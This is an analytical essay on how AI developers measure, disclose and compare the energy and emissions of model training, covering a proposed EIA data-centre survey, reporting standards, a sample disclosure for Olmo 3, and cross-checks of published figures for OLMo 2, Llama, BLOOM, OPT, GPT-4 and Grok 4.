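On 27 November 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), which collects US energy statistics, proposed Form EIA-872, a yearly survey of data centres with computing equipment designed to draw at least 1 MW. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) gives the details from the official notice. The EIA expects 1,400 responses a year, which it estimates will take 12,200 hours in total, or about 8.7 hours each. It plans to run the survey in 2027 to collect data for 2026, and is accepting comments until 26 January 2027.

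The notice does not list the questions, but they may resemble those in a pilot survey. In March 2026, the EIA invited 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, to report on at least one data centre each (EIA, 2026). The topics included electricity consumption, energy sources, site characteristics and server metrics.

Responding to the pilot was voluntary. In April the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter in which the EIA said it planned a mandatory survey, but the November notice doesn't specify whether companies will have to respond.

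The survey would fill a large gap, because even national totals for data centres come mostly from models. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) starts with shipments of computing equipment, estimates the yearly electricity use of each device and simulates the cooling. This method is much like estimating a training run's energy from GPU-hours, and it has similar weaknesses. Metered totals from 1,400 facilities would be a good test of it.

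The survey's definition of a facility is fairly close to the one used for facility energy. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the proposal, a data centre can be a whole building or a clearly defined part of one, including its backup power and cooling. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling also counts.

None of this would give an energy figure for each model. The smallest data centre the survey would include has 1 MW of computing equipment. With a PUE of 1.2, it would use about 10.5 GWh if it ran at full power all year, over seven times the estimated energy for pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model. A data centre might train several models, run experiments and answer users' queries, and some of the work on a model may happen elsewhere, as it did with Olmo 3's synthetic data.

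Suppose a data centre reports 100 GWh for a year, and one model trained on half of its GPUs for three months. If every GPU drew the same power all year, the model's share would be 12.5 GWh. But the yearly total doesn't show whether the other GPUs were idle, or whether the training run drew more power than the work done in the other nine months. The operator would need job records and an allocation rule to work that out.

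A building's total energy use sets an upper limit on the energy used for training there. If developers claimed 80 GWh of training in a building that used 60 GWh, at least one of the figures would be wrong. Outsiders couldn't do this check with the EIA's data, because the agency would publish only combined statistics and keep each facility's answers confidential.

### Technical standards and checklists

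The main technical standard for software, the Software Carbon Intensity specification, leaves users much of the decision about where to set the counting boundary. The Green Software Foundation wrote it, and ISO and IEC published it in 2024 as ISO/IEC 21031. It gives emissions per unit of work, such as per user or per query. Users must state which software and hardware they counted, and can either measure the energy or calculate it. Two developers could therefore follow the standard and still report different boundaries, though readers could see the difference.

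Scope3, a company that estimates emissions from digital advertising, has a more specific checklist for training. It covers the energy used for the final model and for intermediate and preliminary models. For manufacturing emissions, it counts the whole cluster, including hardware that a developer reserved but didn't use. It also lists the generation of training data and the equipment used for development and testing, though in brackets. The checklist is close to a full project boundary, but it doesn't specify where to take the measurements.

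Software tools also have boundaries, which aren't always clear from their names. An overview from the G7 French Presidency (2026) lists what each tool includes and excludes. EcoLogits, for example, estimates the electricity and emissions from using a language model, but excludes training and networking.

The rules and standards differ in whether a reader could tell a meter reading from a GPU-hour estimate:

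| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What its figure covers | Could a reader tell the two apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Annex XI | In force | One model | Not from the required figure alone |
| EU Code of Practice form | In use, voluntary | One model | Yes, if the description of the method is specific |
| EU data-centre rating | Proposed | One facility | It gives no training figure |
| Form EIA-872 | Proposed | One facility | It gives no training figure |
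| ISO/IEC 21031 | Published | Whatever the user includes | Only if the user explains how they got the energy figure |
| MLPerf power rules | In use, voluntary | One benchmark run | Yes, because companies must document their instruments |

The MLPerf rules come closest to describing a measurement properly, but they leave out the energy used by storage and the building. Of these, only the EU form could both apply to a commercial developer's actual training run and record how the developer calculated the energy used. The form would be much more useful with a few more fields for the boundary, the measuring point and the range.

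### Why developers leave the figure out

Commercial secrecy is the hardest objection to disclosure to dismiss, because an energy figure reveals roughly how much computation a company used. If a company published only that it trained a model on H100s, using 1,423 MWh in a building with a PUE of 1.2, a competitor could assume that every eight GPUs and their share of other equipment drew 7.3 to 9.0 kW, and that the GPUs ran at 30% to 40% of their peak speed. Those assumptions give an estimate of between 1.1 × 10²⁴ and 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. The estimate would be fairly good, since the energy and PUE figures are those of the larger Olmo 3 model, whose pretraining took about 1.15 × 10²⁴ operations.

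That matters to a company that keeps the size of its models secret, but less so if it publishes one total for a family of models or for a year's training, since a competitor couldn't easily separate the runs. Secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold the figure from the AI Office, which must keep it confidential and can already request the amount of computation directly.

Developers that rent their machines may also lack data, because the cloud company may not share its meter readings or PUE. Sometimes they can get it by asking. Morrison and colleagues, who trained Olmo 3 in a data centre run by Cirrascale, got their figures for PUE, water use and emissions directly from Cirrascale and its electricity supplier, Austin Energy. Large customers could probably make sharing this information a condition of the contract.

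Another objection is that detailed accounting takes too much work. Morrison and colleagues reply that they did it for a family of models with several sizes, versions and training stages, and counted the experiments too.

Their example shows that an organisation much smaller than the leading AI companies can track GPU-hours and estimate energy by stage. It is weaker evidence that full measurement is easy, because they used a general factor for the rest of the computing equipment and an assumed wattage for the synthetic data. A large company would have more jobs and buildings to track, but also more engineers and better access to the meters in any buildings it owns. The difficulty seems a better reason to publish a rough figure than to publish none.

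Morrison and colleagues recommend that developers report the environmental impact of data generation and every training stage, and give the impact of development at least as a multiple of the final run's. They also want developers to disclose PUE, water use, cooling type and electricity sources, and GPU manufacturers to publish the environmental effects of making their products.

Following these recommendations would clear up most confusion about which runs a figure covers. Readers would still need to know where the power readings came from, how the total accounts for idle hours and how uncertain it is.

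### A model disclosure

The following disclosure covers those points for one run, the pretraining of the larger Olmo 3 model. "Missing" means the information isn't in the main text of the paper by Morrison and colleagues.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Counting boundary | Pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter model. Includes GPUs, other computing equipment and the building. Excludes later stages, development runs, synthetic data and manufacture. |
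| Energy | 1,423 MWh of facility energy, estimated |
| Measuring point | GPU sensors, read more than once a second. **Missing:** how many GPUs the team sampled, and any reading from a server, rack or building meter |
| Hours allocated | 1,050,287 H100 GPU-hours. **Missing:** whether this includes all the time the GPUs were reserved |
| Hours productive | **Missing** |
| Average power | 649 W per GPU, calculated from the published total |
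| Other computing equipment | GPU energy multiplied by 1.74, a general estimate from Epoch AI |
| PUE and its source | 1.2, from Cirrascale. **Missing:** the period it covers |
| Idle time and failed runs | Failed runs counted under development. **Missing:** treatment of idle nodes, restarts and repeated steps during this run |
| Allocation rule | Shared equipment effectively assigned in proportion to GPU energy, through the factor of 1.74. Energy for the base model listed separately from the Think and Instruct versions. |
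| Location and dates | Jupiter cluster, Texas, with power from Austin Energy. **Missing:** start and end dates |
| Uncertainty | **Missing.** Plausible values for the sensors and the 1.74 factor give a range of about 1,170 to 1,490 MWh. |

Olmo 3 is one of the best-documented models, but more than half of these entries are incomplete for it. Most would take little work to fill in if the team kept its logs. The productive hours would be especially useful to anyone planning to repeat the run. If a tenth of the GPU-hours went to repeating lost steps at full power, for example, a team whose machines never failed could save about 140 MWh.

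A rack or server meter would do the most to narrow the range. Even a day of readings during normal training would let the team replace most of the 1.74 factor with a measured value, leaving only network and storage equipment to estimate. The method would also fit comfortably within the 100 words that the EU form recommends. For an entry of 1.4 × 10³ MWh, the description could read:

> This total covers pretraining only and excludes later training stages, experiments, synthetic data and hardware manufacture. We estimated it from GPU sensor readings, which averaged 649 W over 1,050,287 H100 GPU-hours. We multiplied GPU energy by 1.74 to account for other computing equipment, using a general industry estimate, and by a PUE of 1.2 supplied by the data centre. We did not use a server or building meter. Productive hours are not available. The plausible range is 1,170 to 1,490 MWh.

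## Comparing the energy figures of different AI systems

If one developer reports 1,000 MWh and another 130 MWh, the first may have used far more electricity, or may only have counted more of it. A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Find each figure's counting boundary.
2. Recompute each figure from its parts, such as GPU-hours, watts and PUE.
3. Bring both figures to the same boundary. Removing a known factor, such as a stated PUE, is safer than adding an unknown one, so this usually means the narrower boundary.
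4. Choose a unit: energy per run, per token, per operation or per level of performance.
5. Estimate how wrong each figure could be, and check whether the comparison would still hold.

The second step often fails because developers don't publish the details it requires. Morand and colleagues found enough information to estimate GPU-hours for only 234 of the 897 notable models in a database. They propose that every report include a short table with the training time, the type and number of GPUs, the server configuration, how busy the hardware was, and the data centre's type, location and PUE. Readers could then redo an estimate based on rated power. The table has no line for measured power, which would be the most useful addition.

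### An audit of OLMo 2

Two 2025 papers by overlapping teams cover the same training runs of OLMo 2, the model family that the Allen Institute for AI released before Olmo 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, by Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, and the paper by Morrison and colleagues report different energy figures but identical figures for emissions and water.

| | Walsh and colleagues | Morrison and colleagues |
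|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter model, energy | 131 MWh | 157 MWh |
| Emissions | 52 tonnes | 52 tonnes |
| Water | 202,000 litres | 202,000 litres |
| 13-billion-parameter model, energy | 257 MWh | 230 MWh |
| Emissions | 101 tonnes | 101 tonnes |
| Water | 892,000 litres | 892,000 litres |

The two figures for the smaller model differ because the lower one is GPU energy alone and the higher one adds the building's overhead. The cluster had a PUE of 1.2, and 131 × 1.2 is 157. Neither figure includes the energy used by the rest of the servers.

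The same explanation can't work for the larger model, because adding overhead never lowers a total. That model trained mostly on a second cluster, with a PUE of 1.12 and a carbon intensity of 0.351 kg of CO2 per kWh. Multiplying 257 MWh by these two figures gives the 101 tonnes in both reports. Multiplying 257 MWh by the PUE and 3.10 litres of water per kWh gives the 892,000 litres. Starting from 230 MWh gives only 90 tonnes with the PUE applied, or 81 without it.

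Dividing 257 by 1.12 gives 229.5, so someone probably divided by the PUE instead of multiplying. If so, the figure with overhead should be 288 MWh. This is an inference from the tables, and neither report mentions an error, but the emissions and water figures both support it.

The same paper's table of development runs seems to contain a related error. Dividing energy by GPU-hours gives 729 W per GPU for the 7-billion-parameter models, which is above the H100's rated 700 W, and 607 W for the 13-billion-parameter models. Dividing 729 by the first cluster's PUE of 1.2 also gives 607, so only the figure for the 7-billion-parameter models appears to include overhead.

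Correcting both errors raises the energy of the final runs from 913 to 971 MWh and of the development runs from 459 to 473 MWh. Development's share of the total stays at about 33%, so the paper's main finding still holds. However, the 230 MWh figure for the 13-billion-parameter model is 20% too low.

Walsh and colleagues also give a combined total of about 391 MWh for pretraining the two models. That is close to the sum of the GPU figures, 388 MWh, although the surrounding text describes multiplying by PUE, which would raise the sum to about 445 MWh.

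### Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B

In the same table, Walsh and colleagues list 1,022 MWh for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. It has slightly more parameters than OLMo 2 7B, but its figure is 7.8 times as high.

Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the model's page on Hugging Face, gives 1.46 million H100-hours at 700 W, which multiply to 1,022 MWh. Meta describes the wattage as adjusted for PUE, but 700 W is the chip's TDP, so the figure doesn't seem to include any overhead. The right figure to compare it with is therefore the 131 MWh for OLMo 2, which also covers only GPUs.

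Meta used the rated maximum power, while the OLMo team scaled up power readings from one node. Neither OLMo report gives the GPU-hours for this run. If its GPUs averaged 607 W, like those in the development runs, the run took about 216,000 GPU-hours.

With that estimate, the gap splits into three factors:

| Change | Factor | Energy after the change |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, 4.05 trillion tokens, logged power | – | 131 MWh |
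| Train on 15 trillion tokens | × 3.70 | 485 MWh |
| Use Llama's GPU-hours per token | × 1.83 | 886 MWh |
| Assume rated power | × 1.15 | 1,022 MWh |

More training data is the largest factor, and the convention of assuming full rated power is the smallest. This is somewhat surprising, because that assumption is the obvious thing to criticise in Meta's figure.

The middle factor is harder to explain. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 14% more computation per token than one with 7 billion, which leaves a factor of 1.6 to account for. Llama 3.1 can handle much longer texts, up to 128,000 tokens, and training on those takes extra computation. Meta's count may also include more lost time or later training stages. The OLMo team may also have used its GPUs more efficiently, as it worked hard to remove delays.

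The apparent difference between the models also depends on the unit. The table below uses 607 W for both models and the usual six operations per parameter per token.

| Unit | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 131 MWh | 886 MWh | 6.8 |
| Trillion tokens | 32 MWh | 59 MWh | 1.8 |
| 10²³ operations | 77 MWh | 123 MWh | 1.6 |

Energy per run is the right unit for comparing how much electricity each model took to train. Energy per token or per operation is better for comparing how efficiently the developers trained, because it removes the effect of Meta's decision to use more data.

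Energy per unit of performance would be the most useful comparison for someone choosing a model to build on, but performance is the hardest unit to define. Walsh and colleagues report that their OLMo 2 models often match or outperform Llama 3.1 on English academic tests. Judged only on those tests, OLMo 2 got similar results with less than a sixth of the training energy. A comparison that included long documents or the other seven languages Llama 3.1 supports might favour Llama. Meta may also have trained for longer to get a better small model, since small models use less energy each time someone runs them.

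Nobody outside Meta knows how much power its GPUs drew during the training run. If they averaged between 500 and 700 W each, the run used 730 to 1,022 MWh, or 5.6 to 7.8 times as much energy as training OLMo 2.

### When emissions reverse the ranking

Emissions are facility energy multiplied by carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity supplied. Carbon intensity varies much more between places than PUE does, so the model that used more energy can easily have lower emissions.

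BLOOM and OPT, a language model that Meta released in 2022, are similar in size, with 176 billion and 175 billion parameters. Luccioni and colleagues list 433 MWh for BLOOM and 324 MWh for OPT, so BLOOM used about a third more energy. But BLOOM emitted 25 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, while *OPT* (2022) reports 75 tonnes for Meta's model. OPT's emissions were higher because its electricity had a carbon intensity of 231 grams per kWh, about four times the 57 grams for BLOOM's French supply.

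Both energy figures are GPU-hours multiplied by the A100's rated 400 W, without a PUE, so they are close to comparable. Luccioni and colleagues list 70 tonnes for OPT, but 324 MWh at 231 grams per kWh comes to 75 tonnes, which matches Meta's own figure.

Comparing figures with different boundaries could hide this reversal. The 81 tonnes reported in *BLOOM*, the model's technical report, include idle equipment and manufacturing, while OPT's 75 tonnes cover only the GPUs' electricity. Comparing these totals directly would make BLOOM's emissions appear higher.

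The table by Luccioni and colleagues has another mismatch. GPT-3's 1,287 MWh includes a PUE of 1.10, while the other models' energy figures don't include one. GPT-3 therefore appears to have used 21% more energy than DeepMind's Gopher, which is listed at 1,066 MWh. Without the PUE, GPT-3's figure falls to 1,170 MWh and the difference to 10%. *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) reprints the comparison with this mismatch.

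### Local grids and purchased electricity

Two developers can also calculate emissions differently for the same electricity. Location-based accounting uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid, while market-based accounting uses the carbon intensity of the electricity a company has bought through contracts or certificates, wherever it was generated.

Meta reports both location-based and market-based emissions for Llama 3.1. Training the 8-billion-parameter model emitted 420 tonnes by the location-based method and zero by the market-based one. For all three sizes, the totals are 11,390 tonnes and zero. Meta matches all of its electricity use with renewable energy, so it counts its purchased electricity as carbon-free. Matching purchases to consumption over a year doesn't mean the cluster ran on renewable power during training.

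The location-based figure is more useful for comparing training runs. Under Meta's market-based method, a run that wasted half its electricity would have the same reported emissions as an efficient one. There is a reasonable case for crediting a company whose purchases pay for new wind or solar farms, but a separate line can show that credit just as well.

The carbon intensity of electricity can make a large difference to a model's estimated emissions. The Allen Institute for AI trained two versions of the first OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, one on the LUMI supercomputer in Finland and the other in Australia. According to Morrison and colleagues, the LUMI run used 149 MWh and the Australian run 114 MWh. *OLMo* (2024) uses a carbon intensity of zero for LUMI, because it runs on renewable electricity, and the national average of 610 grams of CO2 equivalent per kWh for Australia. The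 estimated emissions were therefore zero for the LUMI run and 70 tonnes for the Australian run.

Zero emissions is slightly too low an estimate even for very clean electricity. Morand and colleagues put the cleanest electricity supplies at 15 to 20 grams per kWh, and at that rate the LUMI run would have emitted 2 to 3 tonnes. Using this estimate barely affects the comparison with 70 tonnes, but it avoids implying that a run can use any amount of electricity without causing emissions.

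Even one company's figures may not be consistent over time. Morrison and colleagues found that Meta used the US average carbon intensity for the first Llama models, didn't specify one for Llama 2, and used a regional figure for Llama 3. To compare emissions across these generations, a reader would have to recalculate them from the GPU-hours.

### One PUE and one grid for every model

When Meta released the first LLaMA models in 2023, its researchers made an early attempt at comparable figures by recalculating the energy and emissions of OPT and BLOOM as if every model had trained in the same data centre. They assumed 400 W per GPU, a PUE of 1.1 and the US average of 385 grams of CO2 equivalent per kWh.

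| Model | GPU-hours | Energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 809,472 | 356 MWh | 137 tonnes |
| LLaMA 65B | 1,022,362 | 449 MWh | 173 tonnes |
| BLOOM | 1,082,880 | 475 MWh | 183 tonnes |

This method removes differences in location by making every column a multiple of GPU-hours. The models therefore rank in the same order by energy and by emissions, and the emissions column adds no information. The method compares only how much GPU time each model took, but it does this well because all three used the same type of GPU.

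Emissions recalculated with the same grid and building assumptions for every system are a poor guide to actual emissions. BLOOM's recalculated emissions are more than seven times the 25 tonnes from the French electricity it used. The method doesn't account for a developer's choice of a clean grid or an efficient building. It also has the usual weaknesses of an estimate from rated power.

The table covers only final runs, which used 777 MWh for LLaMA's four sizes. Meta estimated that the whole project used about 2,638 MWh, based on roughly five months with 2,048 GPUs. Under Meta's own assumptions, however, five months would use about 3,300 MWh, and 2,638 MWh corresponds to four months. Either the period was shorter than stated or the estimate is about a fifth too low.

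### Outside estimates for closed models

For a closed model, an outsider usually has to estimate the GPU-hours as well as the watts. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from the company xAI, took 310 GWh. It published all of the inputs:

246 million H100-hours × 0.7 kW × 0.75 × 2.03 × 1.2 ≈ 315 GWh

The 0.75 is the typical ratio of average to peak power, 2.03 accounts for computing equipment other than GPUs, and 1.2 is the PUE. The result matches the published figure to within rounding.

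These factors give 1.28 kW per GPU, including its share of the power used by everything else. That is close to the 1.35 kW in the published estimate for Olmo 3's pretraining. Assuming 7.3 to 9.0 kW for every eight GPUs and the same PUE would give 270 to 330 GWh for Grok 4, so the conversion from GPU-hours to energy is probably roughly correct.

The GPU-hours are much less certain. Epoch AI estimated them from what was known about Grok 3, the previous model, and from xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. If the true count was half the estimate, the energy would be about 155 GWh, and more accurate values for the other factors would not help anyone detect the error.

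Epoch AI estimates the emissions at 154,000 tonnes, using a rate of 490 grams per kWh for natural gas. Gas turbines at the site appear to have supplied most of the electricity, so this rate is a better choice than the local grid average.

Estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, vary much more:

- *The environmental impact of ICT* cites 7.2 GWh and 3,088 tonnes.
- Morand and colleagues estimate 32.8 GWh and about 15,000 tonnes, including 3,300 tonnes for manufacturing the hardware.
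- *Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) gives a range of 4,240 to 18,870 tonnes.

Morand and colleagues assumed 57 million A100-hours, rated power, a PUE of 1.2 and the average US electricity supply. Over that many GPU-hours, the lower estimate of 7.2 GWh would average only 126 W per A100, less than a third of its rated power, so it must be based on far fewer GPU-hours. Without the estimate's inputs, a reader can't tell whether that lower count is reasonable.

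One way to test an outside method of estimating carbon emissions is to apply it to a model with published figures. Morand and colleagues estimated 220 tonnes for BLOOM, while published figures range from 50 to 80 tonnes. They attribute the difference to their assumptions about where BLOOM was trained and what electricity it used. That fits with Meta's recalculation, which got 183 tonnes for BLOOM from using the US average carbon intensity of electricity alone.

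Their method of estimating GPU-hours is more accurate. When a developer hasn't published the hours, they divide the number of operations in training by 27% of the GPU's peak speed. For the larger Olmo 3 model, this gives about 1.2 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 14% more than the actual 1.05 million. Outside estimates of energy may be more reliable than outside estimates of emissions, at least when the amount of computation is known.

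Morand and colleagues report that most of their other estimates are close to published ones. This agreement is somewhat weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because developers often calculate their published figures from GPU-hours and rated power too, so both figures can be wrong in the same way.

In *Hugging Carbon*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2026) extended outside estimation to 5,227 popular open models. They sorted the models into three tiers by how much their developers had disclosed, and used patterns from the best-documented tier to fill gaps in the others. *Hugging Carbon* estimates the total at 60,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, plus or minus 24,000. If that total includes the three Llama 3.1 models at Meta's location-based figure, they account for nearly a fifth of it, so errors for a few large models could affect the total more than errors for thousands of small ones.

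Wang and colleagues also propose emissions per operation as a standard measure of how sustainably a developer trains its models. This measure is convenient when only the amount of computation is known, but it combines the efficiency of the training with the carbon intensity of the electricity, so an inefficient run on hydropower could score better than an efficient one on gas.

Their formula for filling gaps treats a GPU's power draw as proportional to its speed, because it multiplies both rated power and speed by the same utilization factor, which cancels out. A GPU working at half speed would therefore draw half the power. During Olmo 3's pretraining, however, GPUs drew 93% of their rated power at 31% of their peak speed. The formula will underestimate the energy unless its separate allowance for restarts, debugging and warm-up makes up the whole difference.

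Outsiders have even less information about the newest closed models. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review from September, notes that providers haven't disclosed the full training computation, energy or emissions of several recent models. Outside estimates for the leading closed models of 2026 are hard to find, and any that appear will depend heavily on guesses about GPU-hours.

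### Which comparisons survive a twofold error

If each of two energy figures could be wrong by a factor of two, their ranking is reliable only when the larger is more than four times the smaller, because the larger could be twice its true value and the smaller half its true value. If only one figure is that uncertain, a ratio above two is enough.

| Comparison | Ratio | Safe if one figure is off by two? | Safe if both are? |
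|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 used more energy than Llama 3.1 405B | 8.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B used more energy than OLMo 2 7B | 6.8 | Yes | Yes |
| OPT emitted more than BLOOM | 3.0 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 8B used more energy per token than OLMo 2 7B | 1.8 | No | No |
| BLOOM used more energy than OPT | 1.3 | No | No |
| GPT-3 used more energy than Gopher | 1.1 | No | No |

Grok 4 and Llama were both trained on H100s, so the ratio for Grok 4 is based on GPU-hours. Grok 4 used 246 million and Llama used 30.84 million, a ratio of about 8. Dividing the 310 GWh for Grok 4 by the 21.6 GWh that Llama's GPUs would use at rated power gives a ratio of about 14. Almost half of that apparent gap arises because the Grok 4 figure includes energy used by the rest of the servers and the building, while the Llama figure covers only the GPUs.

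When two energy figures share the same errors, allowing for a twofold error in each overstates the uncertainty in their comparison. The figures for BLOOM and OPT both assume 400 W per A100, so if the true average was 350 W for both, their ratio would stay the same. OPT's GPUs would have had to draw over a third more power on average than BLOOM's to reverse the ranking, which is unlikely because BLOOM's GPUs were busy nearly all the time. BLOOM probably used more energy, assuming that both GPU-hour counts are right.

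Shared conventions don't make energy figures comparable when the GPU-hours are in doubt, as they are for GPT-4. An outsider can't tell whether GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 405B took more energy to train. If GPT-4 took 57 million A100-hours, its GPUs would have used 22.8 GWh at rated power, slightly more than the 21.6 GWh for Llama. If the estimate of 7.2 GWh is closer, GPT-4 used about a third as much as Llama.
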